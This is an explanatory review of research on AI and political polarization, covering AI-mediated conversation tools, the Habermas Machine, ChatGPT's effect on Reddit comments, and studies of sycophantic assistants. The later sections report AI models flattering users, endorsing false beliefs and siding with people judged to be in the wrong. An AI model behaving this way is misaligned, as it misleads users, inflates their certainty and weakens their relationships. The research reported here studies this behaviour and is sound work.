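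Developers cannot avoid influencing feelings, because every answer has some tone. A blunt assistant may make users colder toward their opponents even if nobody intended that. Developers can justify courtesy and accuracy without reference to polarization, so they need no special permission to make an assistant polite or have it correct a false claim about Republicans. But if they train an assistant to raise users' ratings of the other party, they should tell users and let them turn that feature off.

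## AI that helps people talk and agree with each other

Outgroup chatbots and chatbots that argue both take the place of a political opponent. Other systems put the AI between real opponents. The AI may suggest kinder wording before someone sends a message, or collect a group's opinions and draft a statement that everyone can accept. If the exchange goes well, people can credit a real opponent for it. But because the AI supplied some of the courtesy, they may also think each other more courteous than they are.

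Such systems can make political conversations more respectful and bring opinions closer together. There is much less evidence that they make people like their opponents more, mainly because researchers have seldom asked participants about this.

### Rewording messages about gun control

For *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 for online conversations about gun laws. They paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

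The assistant stepped in at the user's first message of more than four words, then at every other turn. It held the message back and offered three other ways to phrase it. Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which a supporter of gun control is about to call the other person incredibly naive for thinking that guns protect democracy. One alternative restates the other person's view ("I understand that you value guns"), another validates it by appreciating the wish to protect democracy, and the third makes the user's own point more politely. The user could send any of these, edit one, or send the original message.

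Users accepted about two thirds of the assistant's suggestions. The accepted versions contained more acknowledgment, hedging and positive emotion than the messages they replaced. They covered the same topics, so people were still arguing for the same positions.

Afterwards, participants answered five questions about the quality of the conversation, such as whether they had felt heard and understood. Four more questions measured democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give opponents the same right to express and promote their views that one wants for oneself. These four were about everyone who disagreed with the participant about guns, not only their chat partner.

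| Outcome, compared with unassisted pairs | Partner of the person with the assistant | Person with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the conversation | Up 4 percentage points | No clear change |
| Democratic reciprocity | Up 2.5 points, or about 6 in full-length conversations | Up by a similar amount |
| Views on gun policy | No additional change | No additional change |
| Effects nearly three months later | None detected | None detected |

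The partners enjoyed the conversation more, probably because they received kinder messages. The users also became more willing to respect their opponents, even though their partners wrote without an assistant. Perhaps writing "I understand" made the users think about the other view, or their partners replied more kindly. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations.

The figure of 6 points is less certain than the others. Only 44% of participants were in conversations that reached the planned length, because many people left early. Argyle and colleagues compared the long assisted conversations with equally long unassisted ones, which is fair only if the assistant did not influence who stayed. If gentler messages kept irritable people in the chat, for example, the two groups would no longer be comparable. The researchers ran several checks, which supported this assumption.

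Respecting an opponent's right to speak is different from feeling warmly toward her. Someone could agree with every item on the reciprocity scale and still rate the other side at 10 degrees on a feeling thermometer. The questions were also about opponents on one policy, not members of a party. Argyle and colleagues reasonably describe reciprocity as a possible precursor to lower partisan animosity, but their experiment did not test whether one leads to the other. Hruschka and Appel's results are a reason for caution, because their receptive chatbot used much the same techniques and made people warmer toward opponents only when it also asked questions.

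Fading effects may matter less here than in a single conversation with a chatbot, because a messaging app could keep suggesting new wordings every day. It is unknown whether people would keep accepting the suggestions or responding to them. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) cites research in which people judged messages less favorably when they believed AI had helped write them. If everyone's phone suggested "I can see you care a lot about this", the phrase would soon stop being evidence that the sender had listened.

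### Whose point of view the suggestions include

Huq and colleagues also tested whether suggested wordings affect whom people choose to talk to. They recruited 711 Americans for 80 online sessions, mostly in the summer of 2025. In each session, 6 to 15 people split into small chat rooms and discussed a topic that divided them, such as whether public schools should ban discussion of sexuality and gender. They talked for four three-minute rounds and could switch rooms.

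Some participants received individual assistance, which helped them express their own position. Others received relational assistance, which also took into account what the other people in the room thought. Relational assistance significantly reduced segregation, meaning the extent to which people ended up in rooms with others who shared their opinion, while individual assistance hardly changed it. Conversations in the relational groups were also more positive, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions. Positive conversations helped keep mixed groups together.

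In a supplementary experiment in May 2026, Huq and colleagues told participants to use the relational approach themselves, without AI, and segregation did not detectably change. They conclude that the AI's help mattered, since people often fail to sound receptive even when they try. However, they ran this test many months after the main experiment, so differences in the participants or the political climate could also have contributed to the different result.

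A man who asks an ordinary assistant to improve his reply to his sister-in-law about immigration will usually get something like individual assistance, because the assistant knows his view but has only his description of hers. On this evidence, that help would neither push him away from people who disagree nor bring him closer to them. But the experiment covered about twelve minutes of conversation between strangers, and choosing to stay in a chat room is a weak sign of affection.

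Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, added AI-written summaries to discussions on simulated social media platforms. People wrote better comments, without a systematic increase in toxicity, but they engaged less. A company that earns money from engagement would therefore have a reason to leave the summaries out.

### How the Habermas Machine works

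A mediator can also work on the substance of a disagreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI system that drafts statements for a group to endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Participants talk privately with the AI and never with each other, as two sides in a dispute sometimes do when a human mediator goes back and forth between separate rooms.

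The process usually involves five people and takes about 15 minutes per question. In this simplified, invented example, Ana, Ben and Carla consider whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.

1. **Private opinions.** Each person writes a short paragraph. Ana is in favor, because people of 16 can work and pay tax. Ben is against, because he thinks they are too easily influenced. Carla is unsure and would like schools to teach more about politics first.
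2. **Candidate statements.** A language model drafts many possible group statements. Suppose there are only three. Statement A supports voting at 16 in all elections. Statement B keeps the age at 18 and calls for better political education. Statement C supports better education together with a trial of voting at 16 in local elections.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the statements.

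| Predicted rank | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Ben | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Carla | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

4. **A simulated election.** If the system counted only first choices, the result would be a three-way tie. Instead it compares the statements in pairs. Ben and Carla prefer C to A, and Ana and Carla prefer C to B, so C wins both contests by two to one.
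5. **A real vote.** The system shows the group its leading statements, and the participants rank these for themselves. Suppose that C wins again.
6. **Critiques.** Each person comments on the winner in private. Ben worries that a trial would become permanent whatever happened. Ana wants the statement to give the reasons for voting at 16.
7. **Revision.** The system drafts new statements that take account of the comments, and repeats the election. The new winner might explain Ana's reasons, propose an independent review that could end the trial, and record that some members still consider 18 the right age. Finally, the participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

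Contests between statements can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The system therefore uses a voting rule, such as the Schulze method, that can still pick a winner by also weighing indirect victories. The rule also stops near-copies of a popular statement from splitting its vote, which is important when a language model writes all the candidates.

Ben can endorse the final statement without changing his mind about the voting age. He may consider it a fair account of the group's views and a tolerable next step. The researchers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, so a high rating does not by itself show that anyone changed their mind.

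### Closer opinions among people who never meet

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group wrote a statement and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result does not show that the AI would outperform an experienced mediator.

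The researchers also asked participants for their positions before and after the deliberation. They measured group agreement as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A group that splits three to two scores 60 − 40 = 20, and one that splits four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. On average, agreement rose by about eight points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups. Participants reported moving closer to the group in 30% of rounds and not changing in 60%.

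Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. Agreement did not change in a separate set of 75 groups, where 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. The benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI specifically, because in an exploratory analysis, opinions converged about as much when a human mediator's statement had won.

The mediator included the minority's views instead of ignoring them to produce agreement. In groups that began divided, the minority averaged 29% of members, and its views had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Opinions still shifted toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

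The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who represented the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. Agreement rose again over three weekly sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. Anyone who used such a system for real decisions would still have to check for slant repeatedly, because even a small slant would affect every group at once.

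These experiments measured positions on issues, ratings of statements and participants' own accounts of whether their views had changed, not feelings about opponents. When the researchers write that groups became less divided, they mean that opinions converged, which is closer to a fall in issue polarization than in affective polarization. Opinions can converge while feelings hardly change, as Walter's first trial showed.

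It is unclear whether this kind of mediation changes how participants feel about their opponents. A group statement could correct misperceptions, for instance by showing people that their opponents have reasons and would accept a compromise. But the participants exchange no greetings or jokes and have no chance to be kind to each other. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that such mediation largely lacks the trust, empathy and reciprocity of a meeting in person, but point out that privacy lets people admit to an unpopular view without embarrassment. Using a feeling thermometer before and after the procedure would largely settle the question, at almost no expense.

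### Deliberative polls

Deliberative polls are the best-known attempt to let ordinary people discuss policy in depth, and researchers have also used them as a benchmark for ordinary assistants. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, give some of them balanced information and time to discuss it, then survey them again. Participants do not have to agree, and their final answers indicate what the public might think if everyone had the chance to study the question.

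*Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls about drug-resistant infections, held in six middle-income countries. Participants received written and video briefings with arguments for and against each proposal. They spent about ten hours over two days alternating between discussions in groups of 8 to 10 and questioning experts. A control group took the final survey without deliberating.

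An AI-assisted video platform from Stanford University ran the small groups. It managed the queue of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk, intervened when people were uncivil and helped each group agree on two questions for the experts. It had a smaller role than the Habermas Machine, because it managed the conversation without writing opinions for the participants.

The strongest evidence about partisan division comes from America in One Room, an in-person event that brought together more than 500 registered American voters for a long weekend in 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that participants moved closer together on policy and their affective polarization fell considerably compared with a control group. The weekend combined briefings, experts, moderated discussion and days of contact with real opponents,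 so it is hard to know which of these made people warmer toward each other. An online platform can reproduce the first three fairly well. If the warmth came mainly from spending time together, AI moderation would preserve the quality of the discussion but lose much of the effect on feelings.

### Scaling up deliberation

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve equal influence, mass participation and careful deliberation at the same time. A deliberative poll provides equality and deliberation, but only for the few hundred people who take part. Tessler and colleagues propose AI mediation as a way to include far more people. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, each agreeing on a statement. The system would then look for common ground among these statements, ten at a time, and finally among the ten statements that result. People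 could inspect the result at every level. The researchers have tested only groups of up to five, and warn that statements for very large groups might become bland.

Even then, every participant would have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this with AI representatives that write and rank consensus statements on their users' behalf. This would save a great deal of effort, but because the users would not meet each other, it could also remove whatever benefit comes from reading an opponent's argument and having to answer it.

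Some critics object to the goal of consensus itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that a system optimized for consensus may conflict with Habermas's view of deliberation, because Habermas does not think discussion should aim at consensus. Other critics it discusses worry that technical fixes depoliticize political questions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record both agreement and disagreement. The objection to consensus has less force for affective polarization, because people can come to respect each other while still disagreeing, as participants in the gun-control experiment did.

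### ChatGPT and political comments on Reddit

The experiments so far used tools that researchers had designed to improve conversations. Most people who use AI to write about politics use a general assistant that nobody has instructed to reduce political division. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effects of such use in 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,000 people on r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit.

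OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The researchers measured how comments changed after that date, up to March 1, 2023, and subtracted the change after the same date a year earlier. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes seasonal patterns.

They measured ideology by comparing the phrases in each comment with those Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. For example, a comment about gun violence scores as more liberal and one about gas prices as more conservative. They measured affective polarization with one program that estimates how toxic a comment would seem to human readers and another that calculates how close its words are in meaning to "hate".

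After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative, by about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues equate this with moving a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1% of the average score of 0.173. They equate this with moving a typical comment into the least toxic 20%. Ranking can make small changes look large when many comments have almost identical scores.

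#### How the researchers identified AI-assisted comments

Reddit does not record who used ChatGPT, so Wang and colleagues looked for signs of AI in the text, including longer comments, more passive verbs and more predictable wording. They also used a detector from OpenAI that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. They labelled the 30% of comments with the lowest scores as "LLM-assisted", meaning that a large language model had probably helped write them.

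This label is unreliable. A fixed cutoff of 30% produces the same share of "assisted" comments whether the true share is 1% or 50%. The detector also gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although most of the sample dates from before ChatGPT existed. People who write long, formal sentences must therefore have written many of the comments with this label. Cutoffs of 10% and 50% gave similar results, but changing the cutoff cannot correct a detector that mistakes formal writing for AI. The explanation for the overall changes in ideology and toxicity depends on the label, although the changes themselves do not.

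#### Stronger agreement and milder disagreement

According to Wang and colleagues, comments became more ideological because of how AI helps people reply. The comments they labelled as AI-assisted shifted toward the position of whatever they were answering. A liberal's reply to another liberal was more liberal than the writer's usual comments, while a reply to a conservative was more moderate. Since people on social media talk mostly to their own side, the overall effect was to make comments more ideological. The researchers consider this consistent with sycophancy.

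This explanation would reconcile the two main findings, because people can become more one-sided by agreeing with their friends, without attacking anyone. The gun-control experiment's findings about wording also make it plausible. But it does not fit the fall in hostility very well. The less active users showed the clearest signs of using AI, and their comments changed most in ideology, yet their toxicity did not fall significantly. Toxicity fell more clearly among the most active users, who showed few signs of using AI.

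Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms and made other people more polite too. They point out that hostility also fell in the comments they classified as human. Their explanation could be right, but hostility would also have fallen in those comments if something unrelated to AI had calmed the forum. The midterm elections took place three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and there had been no such election the year before. The researchers tested whether the ideological shift began at other dates, including around the midterms, and found that it did not. Those tests do not rule out that hostility fell because people were calmer after the election.

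Another problem with calling the result a fall in affective polarization is that hostility fell by almost the same amount in replies to allies and to opponents. Among conservatives, for example, it fell by 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives and by 0.0055 in replies to liberals. The gap between how people treated allies and opponents therefore barely changed, and the forum only became slightly more civil in general.

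Wang and colleagues note that they observed changes in what people posted, not in what they believed or felt. A user who pastes in a courteous reply from ChatGPT may still despise the person who receives it. Users also chose for themselves whether to adopt ChatGPT, so those who did in its first three months may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their comments. An experiment could avoid both problems by giving a random half of a forum's users an ordinary writing assistant for several months, then asking all the users and the people they replied to how warmly they felt toward each political party.

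## Assistants that agree with the user

Wang and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT made political comments on Reddit more one-sided by agreeing with whatever people were replying to. Such agreement could do more damage in private conversations. If someone who is furious with the other party describes its latest outrage to an assistant, and the assistant tells him he is right and adds three more examples, the exchange might leave him angrier.

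Experiments only partly support the worry that assistants that agree with users increase polarization. When researchers told chatbots to flatter people, the chatbots made those people's political opinions slightly more extreme. Ordinary assistants also flatter people, but they left political opinions unchanged in one project and drew people's choices closer together in another. Very little research has measured whether flattery makes people dislike the other party.

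Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not in itself a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. But many political questions have no correct answer. For those, it is more useful to ask whether an assistant presents the arguments against a user's view as readily as the arguments for it.

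### How training rewards agreement

An assistant starts as a language model that predicts text. Its developer then shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model will score agreement more highly.

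Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. In an idealized version of the training, each possible answer becomes more or less likely according to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard the developer pushes the assistant toward high rewards. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the model endorses the belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in 70%. Raters prefer the endorsement to the correction 55% of the time, which in the usual statistical model of such choices implies a reward difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 5, training multiplies the ratio of endorsements to corrections by e^(5 × 0.2),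 or about 2.7, so endorsements rise from 30% to 54% of answers. With β = 10, they rise to 76%.

The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed the belief before training. A model that did so in only 1% of its answers would reach just under 3% with β = 5, so training would add little agreement if the model already answered correctly almost every time. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the assistant more sycophantic.

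Real raters prefer agreement, but not by much. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta examined three datasets of human preferences. Raters favored the more agreeable answer by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models. The margin was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters come from five countries. Raters were not simply rewarding flattery, since the preference was often strongest when the user was right.

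Political conversations may resemble the cases where raters favor agreement. When users made unfounded claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Raters also preferred validation more strongly when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, as many angry partisans are. The difference between the two datasets suggests that a developer could reduce sycophancy by changing whose preferences it collects and how it asks for them.

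Developers train assistants on grades from AI models as well as on human approval, and both can encourage agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested graders that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement. A small model trained on such grades agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one whose grader played down those values. Adding a profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models.

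The best-known failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering. Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* says the company acknowledged the problem within days, withdrew the update, and promised to rely less on short-term feedback from users.

### From agreement to contempt

An agreeable assistant could raise partisan animosity in three steps, which researchers have tested to very different degrees.

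| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| The assistant gives the user mostly facts and arguments for her own side | Yes, in dozens of ordinary models |
| Her opinion becomes more extreme and more certain | Yes. It happened with chatbots told to flatter, but not with ordinary ones |
| She comes to despise people who disagree | Barely. One experiment with agreeing chatbots measured feelings toward the parties, and the result was ambiguous |

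Evidence that assistants take the user's side comes from politics as well as other subjects. Agência FAPESP's *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (2026) describes research in which all 21 language models tested adjusted their wording to match the user's political bias.

One-sided facts can mislead even a careful thinker. In an invented example, a man thinks it 60% likely that a proposed gun law would reduce crime, or odds of 1.5 to 1. An assistant gives him three supporting facts, each twice as likely to exist if he is right as if he is wrong. He doubles his odds three times, to 12 to 1, and is now 92% sure. His reasoning is sound only if the assistant would have reported contrary facts just as readily. If it would have found three supporting facts for either opinion, the three facts are not evidence for his, and he should still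 be 60% sure.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point out that a chatbot is likely to say yes whether a user asks if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which the user suggests an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version for the AI to affirm. In the model, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false certainty. Such models show that the danger is possible, but measuring its size requires experiments.

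### Chatbots told to validate political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants in total, covering four political topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, sets out the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view. They then had a short conversation with one of four versions of GPT-4o:

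- The validating version had instructions to affirm the participant's perspective.
- The challenging version had instructions to question it and introduce alternatives.
- The unprompted version had no special instructions.
- The control version talked about owning dogs and cats.

Afterwards, participants rated their opinion and certainty again. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

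Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that, compared with the conversation about pets, the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The validating chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small, although people who already held an extreme opinion had little room to become more extreme.

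Rathje and colleagues expected the unprompted chatbot to make opinions more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. Iyer concludes that the ordinary model did not behave like a sycophantic one. But it may have flattered people while still telling them some things they did not want to hear.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, supports that second explanation because it separated flattery from facts. Some validating and challenging chatbots supplied facts, and others only expressed agreement or disagreement. When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the validating one ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to the challenging one, but without facts the two groups did not differ. Validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation, so the warm tone that people associate with sycophancy seems to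 have made the chatbot pleasant, while the choice of facts changed opinions.

This agrees with the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that chatbots persuade best when they supply facts and evidence. A sycophantic chatbot with facts uses them to argue for what the user already thinks. But the third experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with one that challenged users, so part of the difference probably came from the challenging chatbot making people more moderate.

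Participants consistently preferred the validating chatbots and chose to talk to them over the challenging ones. They also considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, so people who receive one-sided facts may not realize they should discount them.

The validating chatbots also made participants more likely to consider themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Rathje and colleagues report results on opinions, certainty, self-image and views of the chatbot, but no ratings of the other party or its voters. Feeling smarter and kinder than other people might well lead someone to look down on her opponents, but these results don't show whether it does.

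### Does certainty become contempt?

Kim and colleagues came closest to testing this. The thermometer gap widened slightly among people whose chatbot shared both their party and opinion, and the researchers see their results as a warning about sycophancy.

The evidence that agreeing chatbots increase animosity toward the other party is weaker than the evidence that they widen the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties. Compared with a same-party chatbot that disagreed, one that agreed seems mainly to have protected people's affection for their own party. In an exploratory analysis, the gap was 5.05 degrees wider with the agreeing chatbot among Democrats but only 1.04 degrees wider among Republicans, and the Republican difference could easily be chance.

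Kim and colleagues found that people warmed toward the other party when an agreeing chatbot claimed to belong to it, so the effect of agreement depends on whom it appears to come from. The experiment is hard to apply to ordinary assistants, because they do not usually claim to belong to a party and it included no agreeing chatbot without one.

Other evidence gives little reason to expect contempt to follow automatically. Walter's control chatbot validated people's opinions on Ukraine but barely made them more extreme. On Reddit, comments became more one-sided but slightly less toxic after ChatGPT's release.

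What an assistant agrees with may matter more than how often it agrees. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues covered only policies. A woman who hears good arguments for gun control learns little about the character of gun owners. If she instead tells an assistant that Republicans do not care when children die, and the assistant supplies examples, it gives her a reason to hate them. No experiment here has tested agreement with such claims about a political party, but researchers have tested it in quarrels between individuals.

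### Validation in personal quarrels

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming a person's actions or self-image and not just a factual claim. When people asked for general advice, the 11 leading models they tested endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged that the poster behaved badly in all of these cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

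They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who received approval with people who received disapproval.

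| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply either warm or machine-like | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship could mean apologizing, taking the initiative to improve things or changing one's own behavior. In the live conversations, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

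The tone of the reply and whether it was labeled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to these judgments. Participants trusted advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but the advice influenced them just as much. Labeling replies as AI-generated or giving them a cooler tone would therefore probably not protect users.

The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This suggests one way agreement could harden feelings between partisans, because a person who hears only her own side of a quarrel has little cause to think the other side had reasons. By contrast, the listening chatbots and the AI mediators encouraged perspective-taking, among other things.

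However, the experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The results show that people respond differently to approval and disapproval, but not whether an approving assistant leaves someone more stubborn than no assistant at all. Much of the difference could come from the disapproving replies, which may have persuaded people to apologize. In the imagined conflicts, participants also took the role of someone whom almost everyone considered to be in the wrong, so agreement with them was especially likely to mislead.

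Someone who quarrels with her sister usually wants to keep the relationship, and may have to apologize to do so. She loses nothing by staying angry at strangers in the opposing political party, so an assistant that agrees with her might inflame partisan anger more easily than anger at her sister. But partisan feelings also come from years of experience and news, so one conversation may add little to them.

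Longer use could matter more. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants, including one that lasted three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. If dealing with friends starts to feel like hard work, dealing with political opponents could too, but the research is about close relationships, not politics.

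### An agreeable assistant that drew choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether an ordinary, flattering assistant pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Their 1,510 American participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks. Most tasks involved real money, such as investing, playing a dictator game or guessing an unknown quantity from incomplete evidence. A few resembled political questions, such as how strongly people would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 but caused 10% inflation.

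In each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk with a chatbot with ordinary instructions, or talk with one with the same instructions plus a request to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The conversations lasted up to four minutes, and the chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The researchers measured sycophancy by listing the considerations on each side of every decision and counting the ones the chatbot raised. With ordinary instructions, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. In all 30 tasks, it agreed with participants more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticized them.

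Even so, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their leanings. Among participants who decided alone, those leaning in opposite directions made choices that were 1.03 SD apart on average. After a conversation with the chatbot, the distance was 0.22 SD smaller, a reduction of about a fifth. The estimated distance was smaller in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only nearly significant effect in the other direction was in a task about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

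When the chatbot was told to build confidence, the share of supporting considerations it gave rose to 77%. People who talked to this version made choices about as far apart as people who had decided alone, so the extra sycophancy cancelled the moderating effect but did not reverse it. Across tasks, the chatbots also drew choices together less when they gave a larger share of supporting considerations. This share predicted the effect better than agreement or flattery did, which fits the finding by Rathje and colleagues that facts change opinions and praise makes the conversation enjoyable.

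Conlon and Schwardmann also described their experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% predicted that it would push people's choices further apart. Only six predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would bring choices closer together even though its sycophancy would push them apart.

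The ordinary chatbot probably helped by giving people information. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors fell by 0.12 SD, which more random choices alone would not have caused. Some of the overall effect seems to be an artifact of three tasks with only two options, where any added randomness makes the groups' choices more similar. When the researchers replaced those choices with ratings of certainty, the overall effect was 0.13 SD, still clearly different from zero.

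Polarization in this experiment means the distance between the choices of people with opposite leanings. This is closer to issue polarization than to affective polarization, and participants did not rate people who had leaned the other way.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because the chatbots were not equally sycophantic. Chatbots with ordinary instructions left political opinions unchanged in the work by Rathje and colleagues and made choices more similar in the work by Conlon and Schwardmann. In both, telling the chatbots to validate users shifted the results toward extremity. Ordinary assistants therefore seem not to be sycophantic enough for their one-sidedness to outweigh the useful information they provide, at least for these questions.

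An agreeable answer can still contain unwelcome facts. In one transcript that Conlon and Schwardmann reproduce, a participant was leaning toward taking on more paid counting jobs. The chatbot said this could increase her earnings, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. People who lean toward a choice have often thought less about the reasons against it, so one such warning may influence them more than several reasons they had already considered. A chatbot told to support the participant's opinion with facts would have left the warning out.

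Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people may discount flattery, as they discount advertising claims. The other experiments make this doubtful. Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues thought the validating chatbots were unbiased, and in the study by Cheng and colleagues, some of those who talked to sycophantic chatbots called them "objective" or "fair".

The subject of the conversation probably matters as well. Participants first saw the decision tasks a few minutes before choosing, so they had no reputation or loyalty to defend. By contrast, most adults have heard the main arguments about gun control, and a person who has quarrelled with a friend has a strong interest in being right. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, which counts against the idea that chatbots mislead people whenever values are involved. But they acknowledge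 that sycophancy could do more harm when a question touches on someone's identity or ego, and questions about partisan opponents are of that kind.

The sycophantic chatbot in the live conversations about personal conflicts endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so ordinary assistants may already be too agreeable about quarrels but balanced enough about investments. To find out which pattern applies to partisan feelings, researchers could have people complain about the other party to an ordinary assistant, a flattering one or nobody, and then rate both parties.

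### Will advertising make assistants more flattering?

Ordinary assistants might not stay as they are. William Brady, who led the experiment with rankings on Bluesky, and the psychologist Eli Finkel expect them to get worse. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, a newspaper commentary from 2026, base this prediction on how companies earn money. Their argument has five premises:

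1. Social media companies relied on advertising, so they ranked posts to keep people on their apps, and this promoted divisive content.
2. AI companies are adopting the same business model.
3. A company that earns money from attention gradually designs its product to hold attention, even if advertisers never influence an answer.
4. Validation holds people's attention better than contradiction does.
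5. An assistant that validates people's political grievances will convince them that those who disagree are stupid and wicked.

The comparison with social media is only partly sound. Engagement ranking showed people more hostile posts on Twitter and Bluesky. But when Gauthier and colleagues switched on X's algorithm for people who had not been using it, they detected no change in affective polarization.

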